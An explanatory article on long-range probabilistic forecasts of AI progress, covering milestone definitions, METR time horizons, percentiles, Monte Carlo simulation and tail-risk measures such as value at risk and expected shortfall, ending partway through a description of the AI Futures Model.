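# Long-range probabilistic forecasts of AI progress and how they report tail risk

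## What does a long-range probabilistic forecast of AI contain?

A long-range probabilistic forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) is an estimate of how capable AI systems will become, or how they will affect the economy and society, over years or decades. The forecaster assigns probabilities to many possible dates or outcomes instead of naming one. Most such forecasts concern an arrival date, the date when AI first meets a stated milestone, such as doing most paid work as well as people do. Forecasters make these estimates by surveying researchers, pooling predictions on forecasting platforms and markets, modelling the growth of computing power, and extending measured trends in what AI systems can do.

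These estimates have changed a lot in a few years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, that the median forecast on the platform Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. A planner who relied on the 2020 median would have had to bring their plans forward by 37 years. Planners therefore have a practical reason to look at a forecast's spread and the probability at its extremes, as well as its median.

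### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. Capability existence is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Operational deployment is when that ability becomes part of widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a significant scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists transformation, so a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

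To forecast when an AI capability will have social effects, a forecaster must also estimate the delay between the capability's arrival and those effects. Historical evidence leaves that delay very uncertain. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains lagged the first adoption of electricity by two to four decades. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, for example, had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. Suppose we knew that a capability would arrive in 2032, but the delay could be anything from 2 to 30 years. The effects would then begin somewhere between 2034 and 2062.

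The next advance in capability can also arrive before an earlier stage has finished. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander separately estimates how long AI will take to go from human-range to superhuman and how long human-range AI will take to spread through the economy. His median is longer for the spread, so in most of the futures he considers, superhuman AI exists before human-range AI has finished spreading.

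In 2023 AI researchers gave 2047 as their median date for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69 years between these answers probably reflect the phrasing of the questions more than any expected delay in deployment. Sarma and colleagues describe the automation question as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's account of its simulation, gives the wording as all human occupations becoming "fully automatable". An occupation can be automatable while everyone in it still has a job. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably also do every occupation, so on this wording both questions are about capability.

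### The milestones

In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord says a common error is to forecast very different things using the same words. The milestones below matter most for long-range forecasts.

| Milestone | Condition for arrival | What a forecast of it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | AI can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of domains | Capability |
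| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | In some surveys, AI can do most human professions as well as a typical person; in others, machines outperform people at every task | Capability |
| Automated Coder (AC) | An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Capability in one kind of work |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Capability in one kind of work |
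| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Capability |
| Transformative AI | AI changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | Effects on society |

AGI has many definitions, and the table gives the working definition that Sarma and colleagues adopt. HLMI is more ambiguous, because the abbreviation covers two quite different thresholds. One is doing most professions as well as a typical person, and the other, which is much higher, is beating people at everything. The 2047 median is for the higher threshold.

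Automated Coder has a more exact definition. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as a choice between laying off all human software engineers and giving up AI for software engineering. In the group's model, a company passes the test if its project moves as fast with AI doing all the coding, on 5% of the company's computing power, as it would with human coders and no AI. Because the human coders in this comparison work without AI, a company could pass the test and still gain something by keeping its engineers.

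Many milestone forecasts are also conditional, meaning the probability holds only if some other event or scenario occurs. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that SAR will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would need to lower that probability before using it.

### The time horizon

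Milestones such as AGI lie in the future, so forecasters extrapolate from what they can measure now. Many use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs to do the task.

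METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled professional, in most cases by paying people to attempt it. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the chance of success. In a standard form of such a curve, the chance of success on a task of human length t is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. With the invented values h = 2 hours and β = 1, the chance reaches 80% at tasks of 30 minutes, so the same agent has a two-hour horizon at one reliability and a half-hour horizon at the other.

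A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent runs, since agents usually finish much faster than people do. The suite, which METR (2026) enlarged from 170 to 228 tasks, consists mainly of software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear criteria for success. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks. It also puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. Since May 2026 METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so even the starting point of an extrapolation is now uncertain.

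Ordinary work is messier than the tasks in METR's suite, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the gap between performance on the suite and performance in ordinary work is large and growing. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months of data from one company are too little to settle a long-run growth rate, but they are a good reason not to treat a forecast of METR's measure as a forecast of what AI will do in ordinary work.

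A forecaster who extrapolates the time horizon must also decide which task length corresponds to the milestone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does.

### Probability, percentiles and simulation

A probability distribution assigns a share of the total probability to each possible outcome. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord splits a TED-AI forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project into American presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms. The next term is the most likely, but under this forecast, a plan based on that term has a 65% chance of being wrong about the timing.

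A percentile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For an arrival date, p10 is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 10% chance of having arrived, and p50 (the median) and p90 are the dates for 50% and 90%. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave a p10 of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a p90 of 2085 for Automated Coder. His median was five years after his p10, but his p90 was more than fifty years after his median. He has since moved to earlier dates, but this shape is typical. Statisticians call a distribution with one long side skewed, and the distance from p10 to p90 is one measure of its dispersion, or spread.

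Analysts often obtain a distribution by Monte Carlo simulation. They draw a random value for each uncertain input, run the model, record the result, and repeat this thousands of times. For example, suppose that AI has a time horizon of 16 hours today, that the horizon doubles every 4 to 7 months, and that a milestone requires a horizon between one month and 100 years of human work, at 2,000 working hours a year. The fastest possible draw needs 3.4 doublings of 4 months each, which takes about 14 months. The slowest needs 13.6 doublings of 7 months each, which takes almost eight years. After 10,000 runs, the analyst sorts the dates from earliest to latest. The 1,000th is p10, the 5,000th is p50 and the 9,000th is p90. The example is invented, but Kokotajlo raises the same range when he asks whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough for Automated Coder, or whether it would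 take a 100-year horizon.

Uncertainty about the required horizon in that example is parameter uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a model's inputs, which better evidence could reduce. Chance variation remains even when the inputs are known. For example, in METR's repeated runs on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest, even though nothing changed between attempts. More runs on a task with mixed results would improve the estimate of its success rate but would not make the outcome of the next attempt any more certain. In a forecast over decades, parameter uncertainty will usually matter more, because independent fluctuations around a trend partly cancel, whereas a wrong doubling time shifts the forecast for every later year in the same direction.

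The time horizon's doubling time may also change, which would make the trend non-stationary, meaning that its rate of growth or variability changes over time. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) reports that the horizon has doubled every 7 months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every 4 months in 2024. Over four years, doubling every 7 months multiplies the horizon by about 116, and doubling every 4 months multiplies it by 4,096. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, concludes that when growth is exponential or faster, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median may be of little use to a decision-maker.

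### Why a median is not enough

Two forecasts of AGI can share a median and still call for different plans. In an invented example, both have a median of 2036, but one has a p10 of 2034 and a p90 of 2039, while the other has a p10 of 2028 and a p90 of 2085. A ministry that trusts the narrow forecast can spend several years training inspectors and drafting laws. A ministry that trusts the wide one faces a one-in-ten chance of AGI by 2028, so it needs an emergency plan that its present staff could carry out. It also faces a one-in-ten chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2085, so it would be unwise to spend its whole budget on that plan.

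Ord makes the same complaint about real forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030, about four years away when Ord wrote, with an 80% interval from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord expects almost everyone who hears "4 years" to think it means roughly three to five. He also worries that forecasters' reputations will suffer if a well-known year passes without incident. He recommends planning for the whole range, with some extra weight on early arrival, when people would be least prepared, and with room for slow projects such as founding a research field. He estimates that a new book needs about five years to have real impact, and that transformative AI has only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time.

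In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi expects faster progress than Ord does but reaches a similar rule for planning. He rejects both plans that would take too long if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and plans that would fail, with no fallback, if the crucial events came later.

A forecast of when AI will arrive has two tails, which are the extreme parts of its distribution. In the early tail, AI arrives much sooner than expected. In the late tail, it arrives after many decades, and beyond that there is some probability that it arrives after this century or never. Kokotajlo has short timelines, but in December 2025 he still gave a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years, which leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than a century or never arrives.

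If a forecast gives "never" any probability at all, the distribution has no finite average arrival date. The median still exists as long as "never" has less than 50%, and p90 exists only if "never" has less than 10%. In simulations, some runs reach the last simulated year without meeting the milestone. Suppose 1,500 runs out of 10,000 end this way. An analyst who discards them will report the 4,250th date as the median instead of the 5,000th, which makes AI look closer than the model implies. The analyst should instead count those runs and publish their share.

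### What forecasters publish and what they leave out

The better forecasts now give more than a single year. The AI Futures Project publishes medians, percentiles and whole curves for several milestones, lets readers change the inputs on a website, and separates its model's output from its members' final judgement. This separation matters because the two can differ widely. Lifland's model gave a p90 of 2062, but he moved it to 2085, partly to allow for unknown mistakes and limitations in the model, which running more simulations would not account for.

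Most of the forecasting methods that Sarma and colleagues review address capability, and deployment and social effects get much less attention. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) omits the effects of AI on the wider economy that would feed back into AI progress. It names GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, as one that includes them. Sarma and colleagues also find that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because a bare probability does not show how their own choices would change it. The review recommends forecasts conditional on particular investments, strategies or diplomatic moves.

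Timelines also usually don't include losses. A distribution of dates shows how likely early arrival is, but not how much harm it would do, and which tail is harmful depends on the user. A safety regulator is probably more concerned about early arrival, while an investor who has borrowed to build data centres has more to fear from late arrival. Measures of tail risk such as expected shortfall, which is the average loss over, for example, the worst 5% of outcomes, require a loss for every outcome. To calculate one from an AI timeline, a reader must first decide how much loss would result from arrival in 2028, in 2060 or never, and who would bear it.

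## How are spread and tail risk measured?

An analyst can measure the spread of an AI forecast from its arrival dates alone. But the main measures of tail risk come from banking and insurance, where they apply to financial losses, so they need some changes before they fit a forecast of dates.

### Measures of spread

The p10–p90 range covers the middle 80% of the probability. The interquartile range runs from p25 to p75 and covers the middle half. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean:

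SD = √E[(X − μ)²]

where X is the uncertain quantity, μ is its mean and E stands for the average over the whole distribution. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean. It has no unit, so an analyst can use it to compare the spread of a quantity in years with that of a quantity in dollars.

An invented forecast shows how these measures behave when a distribution is skewed. Suppose the wait for AGI is 2 years with 15% probability, 5 years with 20%, 8 years with 25%, 15 years with 20%, 40 years with 15% and 100 years with 5%. The table gives the four measures for this forecast and for two variants that change only the last 5%.

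| Measure | Last 5% is 100 years | Last 5% is 500 years | Last 5% is "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| p10–p90 range | 38 years | 38 years | 38 years |
| Interquartile range | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Standard deviation | 22.5 years | 107 years | No finite value |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.3 | 2.9 | No finite value |

The standard deviation squares each distance from the mean, so a few very late runs can determine most of it. It is also hard to interpret for a skewed forecast. In the original version, the mean wait is 17.3 years, and one standard deviation below the mean is a date five years in the past. If "never" has any probability, the mean is not finite, so the standard deviation and the coefficient of variation do not exist. The interquartile range exists if "never" has a probability below 25%, and the p10–p90 range exists if it is below 10%.

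The coefficient of variation can also mislead when analysts calculate it from calendar years, because their zero is arbitrary. If an analyst in 2026 divides the standard deviation of 22.5 years by the mean date, 2043, instead of the mean wait, the result is about 1% and the forecast looks extremely precise.

Percentiles are therefore the safer choice for arrival dates, but a single figure for the range can hide whether most of the uncertainty lies before or after the median. For example, most of Lifland's range for Automated Coder lay after his median. It is better to publish the percentiles themselves than the distance between them.

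Percentiles are stable because they do not depend on how extreme the outcomes beyond them are, but for the same reason they do not show the shape of the tail. A p10 of 2028 is compatible with either a 9% chance of AGI next month or no chance before late 2027, which are very different forecasts for someone who has to prepare for early arrival.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Let L be the loss, in dollars, lives or any other unit, and let α be a probability close to 1, such as 95%. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount c for which the loss has at least an α chance of being no greater than c:

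VaR_α(L) = min{c : P(L ≤ c) ≥ α}

The 95% VaR is therefore the p95 of the loss. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α of outcomes. Mathematically, it is the average of all the percentiles from α upwards:

ES_α(L) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(L) du, with u running from α to 1

Some papers count gains as positive and use α for the small share in the tail, so comparing figures requires checking each paper's convention. Many papers call expected shortfall (ES) conditional value at risk (CVaR). *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) proves that the two are the same quantity.

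Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss in the worst 5% of cases, and expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in those cases, as Acerbi and Tasche (2001) explain in *Expected Shortfall*. Almost all banks and regulators used VaR at the time, and Acerbi and Tasche thought it strange that the smallest of the bad losses had become the standard figure. Two portfolios can have the same VaR even if the losses beyond it are ten times larger in one than in the other.

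Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a way to calculate ES without knowing VaR beforehand:

ES_α(L) = min over c of { c + E[(L − c)⁺] / (1 − α) }

Here (L − c)⁺ is the amount by which the loss exceeds c, or zero otherwise. If c is a reserve of money and α = 95%, each dollar in the reserve costs one dollar, and each dollar of loss beyond the reserve costs 20, because 1/(1 − α) is 20. One more dollar in the reserve saves 20 × P(L > c) dollars on average, so it is worth adding as long as the chance that the loss exceeds the reserve is above 5%. That chance reaches 5% when c equals VaR. The lowest total cost is therefore VaR plus the average excess over VaR in the worst 5% of outcomes, which is ES.

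### Two losses that VaR and ES rank in opposite order

Losses A and B are invented examples, perhaps in billions of dollars of damage from an AI accident. Loss A has a 90% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 11. Loss B has a 98% chance of being 1 and a 2% chance of being 51.

| Measure | Loss A | Loss B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 7 |
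| 95% VaR | 11 | 1 |
| 95% ES | 11 | 21 |
| 99% VaR | 11 | 51 |
| 99% ES | 11 | 51 |

A and B have the same mean, median and interquartile range. A looks much more dangerous by 95% VaR, which is 11 for A and 1 for B, because the chance that the loss is 1 is only 90% for A but 98% for B. B looks worse by 95% ES. A's worst 5% consists entirely of losses of 11, so its ES is 11. B's worst 5% consists of the 2% with a loss of 51 and another 3% with a loss of 1, so its ES is (0.02 × 51 + 0.03 × 1) / 0.05 = 21. The minimisation formula gives the same answer for B, since its minimum is at c = 1, where it equals 1 + 20 × 1.

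Analysts often calculate ES by averaging every loss at or above VaR. This is correct when losses vary continuously, but for B it gives 2, because every possible loss is at least 1. Averaging only the losses strictly above VaR gives 51, which is also wrong. Acerbi and Tasche correct for this by including only as much of the probability at VaR as it takes to fill the worst 5%:

ES_α(L) = { E[L × 1(L > v)] + v × (P(L ≤ v) − α) } / (1 − α), where v = VaR_α(L)

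and 1(L > v) equals 1 when the loss exceeds v and 0 otherwise. The correction matters for AI forecasts that consist of a handful of scenarios, each with a probability and a loss. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, extended their own method to such cases, which they considered important because so many models rely on scenarios and finite samples.

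The choice of α also affects the ranking. At 99%, both measures put B far above A, but at 90% A and B have the same ES, 11. B's VaR jumps from 1 to 51 when α passes 98%, so an analyst can publish either figure by choosing the level. B's ES rises gradually, from 21 at 95% to 34 at 97% and 51 at 98%. Acerbi and Tasche prove that, for any distribution, ES never jumps when the level changes. Even so, an analyst would do well to report ES at several levels.

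ES is a better measure for a government or insurer that bears a company's excess losses than for the company's owners. Suppose an AI company holds reserves of 10 and goes bankrupt if it loses more. Its owners can't lose more than the company, so they might reasonably prefer B, which has a 2% chance of ruin, to A, which has a 10% chance. The public bears whatever the company can't pay, which is 1 in A's bad outcome and 41 in B's. That averages 0.1 for A and 0.82 for B.

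Most advice to AI companies covers tools other than VaR and ES. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that AGI companies could use for catastrophic risks, with neither VaR nor ES among them. They strongly recommend risk matrices, which are grids that place each risk by its likelihood and its consequences. A matrix would probably put A and B in different cells, but the company would still need a rule for deciding which cell is worse. A matrix has the advantage of needing only rough categories, while ES requires a numerical loss and a probability for every outcome, and for an AI catastrophe those numbers may be little more than guesses.

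### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties any measure of risk should have, for market risks and for others. They proposed four and used the word coherent for measures that have them all. If ρ(L) is the risk of a loss L, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if L is at least as large as M in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≥ ρ(M).
- Subadditivity: ρ(L + M) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(M), so combining two risks never makes the total greater than the sum of the parts.
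- Positive homogeneity: ρ(hL) = hρ(L) for any positive number h, so doubling every loss doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: ρ(L + a) = ρ(L) + a, so a certain extra loss of a raises the risk by exactly a.

ES has all four properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity, as Acerbi and Tasche show with two risky bonds that never default together. The same arithmetic applies to two AI developers. Suppose each has a 3% chance of causing an accident that costs 100, and at most one accident can happen. Each has a 97% chance of causing no loss, so its 95% VaR is zero. Together they have a 6% chance of a loss of 100, so their joint 95% VaR is 100. A regulator who set reserves by adding their separate VaRs would set aside nothing.

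The same regulator would have been safe using ES. Each developer's 95% ES is 0.03 × 100 / 0.05 = 60, and the sum of 120 covers the joint ES of 100. VaR also fails if both accidents can happen and are independent, because the chance of at least one is then 5.9%, which is above 5%, so the joint VaR is still at least 100.

VaR can also be lower for a concentrated portfolio than for a diversified one. An investor who puts everything into one of the bonds has a 3% chance of losing 100 and a VaR of zero. Splitting the money equally between the two gives a 6% chance of losing 50 and raises VaR to 50. ES falls from 60 to 50, as one would expect from diversification.

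Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call value at risk (VaR) a measure of risk, and compare using it to measuring temperature with a barometer. They think the risk of a whole should equal the sum of the risks of its parts only if all the parts can go wrong at once, and should otherwise be smaller. They would accept a better set of axioms, but do not believe that any sensible set could allow violations of subadditivity.

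Some of the axioms are open to reasonable objections. Subadditivity implies that merging two companies never adds risk, but after a merger the failure of one can bankrupt the other, which separate legal liability would have prevented. Positive homogeneity looks doubtful for catastrophes, since an accident that kills twice as many people may be more than twice as bad if it also destroys the institutions that would organise the recovery. Later researchers proposed a weaker requirement, convexity, which keeps the benefit of diversification without assuming that risk grows in proportion to size. An analyst can also assign larger losses to outcomes that prevent recovery and then calculate ES as usual.

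The dispute matters less when losses follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). VaR is coherent in that case, as Rockafellar and Uryasev note, because VaR and ES both equal the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. At the 95% level, the multiples are about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for ES. Losses from AI are unlikely to be normal, since most forecasts give a large probability to small losses and a small probability to enormous ones.

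### Measuring the tails of arrival dates

An arrival date is not a loss, but an analyst can still average a tail of its distribution. If T is the wait until the milestone, the mean of the earliest share q of outcomes is

(1/q) × ∫ T_u du, with u running from 0 to q

where T_u is the wait at percentile u. Acerbi and Tasche call this quantity the tail mean. It exists for any forecast whose earliest share contains actual dates, even if AI might never arrive, because runs without an arrival belong at the other end of the distribution.

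Suppose a forecaster runs 100 simulations and the five earliest arrivals come after 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 years. The p5 is 3 years and the mean of the earliest 5% is 2 years. If they had come after 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3 years, the p5 would still be 3 years, but the mean would be 1 year. A reader can't work out this mean from a published p10, median and p90. They need the individual runs or the whole curve, which is a good reason for forecasters to publish one or the other.

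The late tail is harder to measure, because any chance that the milestone never arrives makes the tail's mean infinite too. The forecaster can instead state the probability that the milestone has not arrived by a given year, such as 2100, and separately report the mean of late arrival dates, assuming the milestone does arrive.

For someone with a plan to finish, a more useful quantity is the shortfall in years of preparation. If the plan takes d years, the shortfall is

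S = max(d − T, 0)

This is a loss, so VaR and ES both apply to it. It cannot exceed d, and a run in which AI never arrives counts as zero, so its ES is finite. In the original illustration, a 4-year plan has shortfalls of 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 years in the five earliest runs. The 95% ES is their average, 2 years, which equals the plan's length minus the mean arrival date in those runs.

That shortcut gives the wrong answer when some of the earliest runs arrive after the plan is complete. With a two-year plan, the shortfalls are 1, 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 years, so ES is 0.3 years, but the shortcut gives zero. ES also weights every missing year equally, even when some would cause more harm than others. If the first two years of a four-year plan are enough to train emergency staff and the rest produces only refinements, arrival after one year is much more than twice as harmful as arrival after two and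 a half. The analyst should then replace years with an estimate of the harm from each shortfall.

### Calculating expected shortfall from simulation runs

An analyst calculates ES from a simulation by sorting the losses from all runs and averaging a chosen share of the worst. With 10,000 runs, the 95% ES is the average of the worst 500 and the 99% ES is the average of the worst 100. Acerbi and Tasche prove that this average converges to the true ES as the number of runs grows.

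The matching estimate of VaR does not always converge, and loss B at exactly the 98% level is an example. Out of 10,000 runs, about 200 will have a loss of 51. The VaR estimate is the 9,800th loss in the sorted list, which is 1 if there are 200 or fewer such runs and 51 if there are 201 or more. The estimate will keep switching between 1 and 51 even with more runs. The ES estimate moves much less. With 190 large losses it is 48.5, and with 200 or more it is 51.

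An analyst can also estimate ES from n runs with the minimisation formula:

ES ≈ min over c of { c + [1/(n(1 − α))] × Σ (L_k − c)⁺ }

where L_k is the loss in run k. This version is most useful when the analyst wants to find the best plan as well as measure its risk. A funder might, for example, want to know what share of a budget should go to emergency measures and what share to slow research. Rockafellar and Uryasev prove that minimising this kind of expression over the plan and c together gives the plan with the lowest ES. If the loss in each run is a convex function of the plan, which means that mixing two plans never does worse than the average of the two, a search can't get stuck at a plan that only looks best among its neighbours. VaR gives no such guarantee, and the search for the lowest VaR can end at many false solutions.

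The sampling error of ES can be large, because only the runs in the tail carry information about how bad the tail is. For continuous losses and a large number of runs, the minimisation formula leads to an approximate standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value:

SE ≈ √{ [s² + α(ES − VaR)²] / [n(1 − α)] }

where s² is the variance of the losses within the tail. The number in the denominator is not the n runs that the analyst performed but the n(1 − α) runs that ended in the tail.

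How much this matters depends on the shape of the tail. If the chance of a loss above x is e^(−x), very large losses are extremely rare. The true 99% ES is then 5.6, and an estimate from 10,000 runs has a standard error of 0.14, or 2.5%. If the chance is instead x^(−2.5), for x of at least 1, the true 99% ES is 10.5 and the standard error from 10,000 runs is about 1.0, so an analyst could easily report anything from 8.5 to 12.5. Reducing the error to 1% would take a million runs. If the tail is heavy enough, the variance is infinite and this error formula no longer applies. In the most extreme cases, ES itself is infinite.

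A small sample can miss the tail. With only 100 runs of loss B, there is a 13% chance that no run has a loss of 51. The analyst would then report a 95% ES of 1 instead of 21 and could not see the mistake from the results. With 10,000 runs, the estimate is typically within about 1.4 of the correct value. Analysts can check for this problem by repeating the simulation with new random draws and comparing the results. They can also use importance sampling, which means drawing extreme inputs more often than they naturally occur and giving those runs less weight in the average.

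More runs reduce only the error from random sampling. If the true probability of B's large loss is 3% instead of 2%, its 95% ES is 31, not 21. This one-percentage-point error in a single input changes the ES by about seven times the sampling error of 10,000 runs. Nobody knows the probability of a major AI accident to within one percentage point, so an ES figure for AI should come with a range of results across other plausible inputs. ES forecasts are also harder to score against actual outcomes than percentile forecasts are.

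### Starting from a threshold

A decision-maker may know what loss would be intolerable and want to know how likely it is. The probability of exceeding that loss is one measure, but like VaR, it does not depend on how far losses go beyond the threshold. Buffered probability of exceedance, which began as a measure of the risk that structures fail, does account for this. For a threshold x, it is the share of outcomes, counting from the worst, whose average loss equals x. This share is 1 − α, where α is the level at which ES equals x.

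The minimisation formula leads to a direct way of calculating it. ES at level α is at most x if some reserve c gives a total cost of at most x, and rearranging that condition gives

bPOE(x) = min over c < x of E[(L − c)⁺] / (x − c)

for any x between the mean and the largest possible loss. For loss B and a threshold of 21, the minimum is at c = 1, where the value is 1/20, or 5%. The ordinary probability that B exceeds 21 is only 2%. If the large loss were 101 instead of 51, the ordinary probability would still be 2%, but the buffered probability would double to 10%.

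The same idea works for dates. If the five earliest of 100 runs arrive after 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 years, then 3% of runs arrive within two years, and the earliest 5% arrive after two years on average. A government that needs two years to pass emergency legislation could report both figures. The 3% figure is easier to explain, but the two-year average also reflects how early the earliest runs arrive.

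## How does a simulation produce a distribution of arrival dates?

A Monte Carlo simulation of AI progress needs a rule for how capability grows and a level of capability that counts as the milestone. The AI Futures Model uses such a simulation to produce its arrival dates, and it builds on earlier attempts to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need.

### From biological anchors to simulated research

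The earliest of these forecasts compared the number of operations per second that computers could perform with the number in a human brain. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. In about 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and how far better algorithms would reduce that amount. Its median date for transformative AI was 2050. Forecasters combine growth in computation and improvements in algorithms into a quantity called effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by software efficiency. If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with a tenth of the computation, a company that keeps the same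 hardware has ten times as much effective compute.

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE set the requirement as Cotra did and also simulate the research that produces better algorithms and chips. Both divide this research into many tasks and estimate how much effective compute must grow to go from automating 20% of the tasks to automating all of them. As AI automates more tasks, research speeds up and the remaining tasks are automated sooner. Davidson's settings give AGI in 2040, and GATE's median settings give 2034.

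Computing power and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected. According to the AI Futures Project, his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run on newer data. Cotra, who now works at METR, has moved her forecast a long way from 2050. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that Anthropic already appears to be progressing at twice its previous fastest sustained rate, plausibly because of AI. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This is a conditional calculation, not her new median.

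The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on computing power have a surprisingly good record. This seems generous, since Moravec's first date was wrong and the late 2020s aren't over. But the brain comparison at least gave forecasters a fixed target when AI systems were too weak to extrapolate from.

### How the AI Futures Model works

By December 2025 the AI Futures Project believed that measured AI performance had become a better basis for forecasts than comparisons with the human brain. Its model simulates a leading AI company. The inputs include the company's future computing power and human workforce, how much AI already speeds up coding, and how quickly AI improves at research. Only some of these inputs are based on data, and the group calls the rest intuitive guesses. Each forecaster in the group supplies their own probability distributions for the inputs, so the same equations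 produce a different forecast for each person.

Each run repeats a loop. The model adds up the coding labour that people and AI agents supply, then calculates how much experimental research the company can do with that labour and its computing power. This research improves the software. Better software and more training computation raise effective compute, which makes the next AI more capable, so it supplies more coding labour. The August 2026 version also expresses capability as a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It starts from a score of 161 and a growth rate of 15 points a year, and every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points.

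The first of the model's three stages, the automation of coding, ends with Automated Coder (AC). The original version estimated the effective compute needed for AC by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a length the forecaster guessed would be enough. Because the horizon is extrapolated against effective compute instead of calendar time, AC's arrival date changes if investment slows, chips or electricity run short, or AI speeds up the research.

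In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the group's term for skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the best human researcher. How long the stage lasts depends partly on how good AI's taste already is when AC arrives, and on how much a company gains from faster coding when it has too little computing power to run all the experiments it wants.

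The third stage covers the period after AI has made human researchers unnecessary. AI advances through Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). The AI Futures Project sets the gap between ASI and the best humans at twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. In some runs, AI gets from SAR to ASI within months. In others, progress stops accelerating and ASI arrives only once more computing power is available. With Lifland's inputs in December 2025, 26% of runs went from AC to ASI in under a year and 43% in under three years. He raised these figures to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model omits the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy.

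Runs with an early AC also tend to have a short interval between AC and ASI. A government planning for the early tail would therefore have less time to prepare before AC and less time to react afterwards. Kokotajlo doubts this link because he thinks the interval could be extremely short if AC comes late, when companies will have accumulated so much computing power.

### A forecast from three numbers

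In August 2026 the group published a much simpler calculation, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. If AI doubles the speed of a company's programmers, the speed-up is 2x. The calculation assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, since a speed-up of 1x means that AI is no help at all. The number of months until AC is then

T = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

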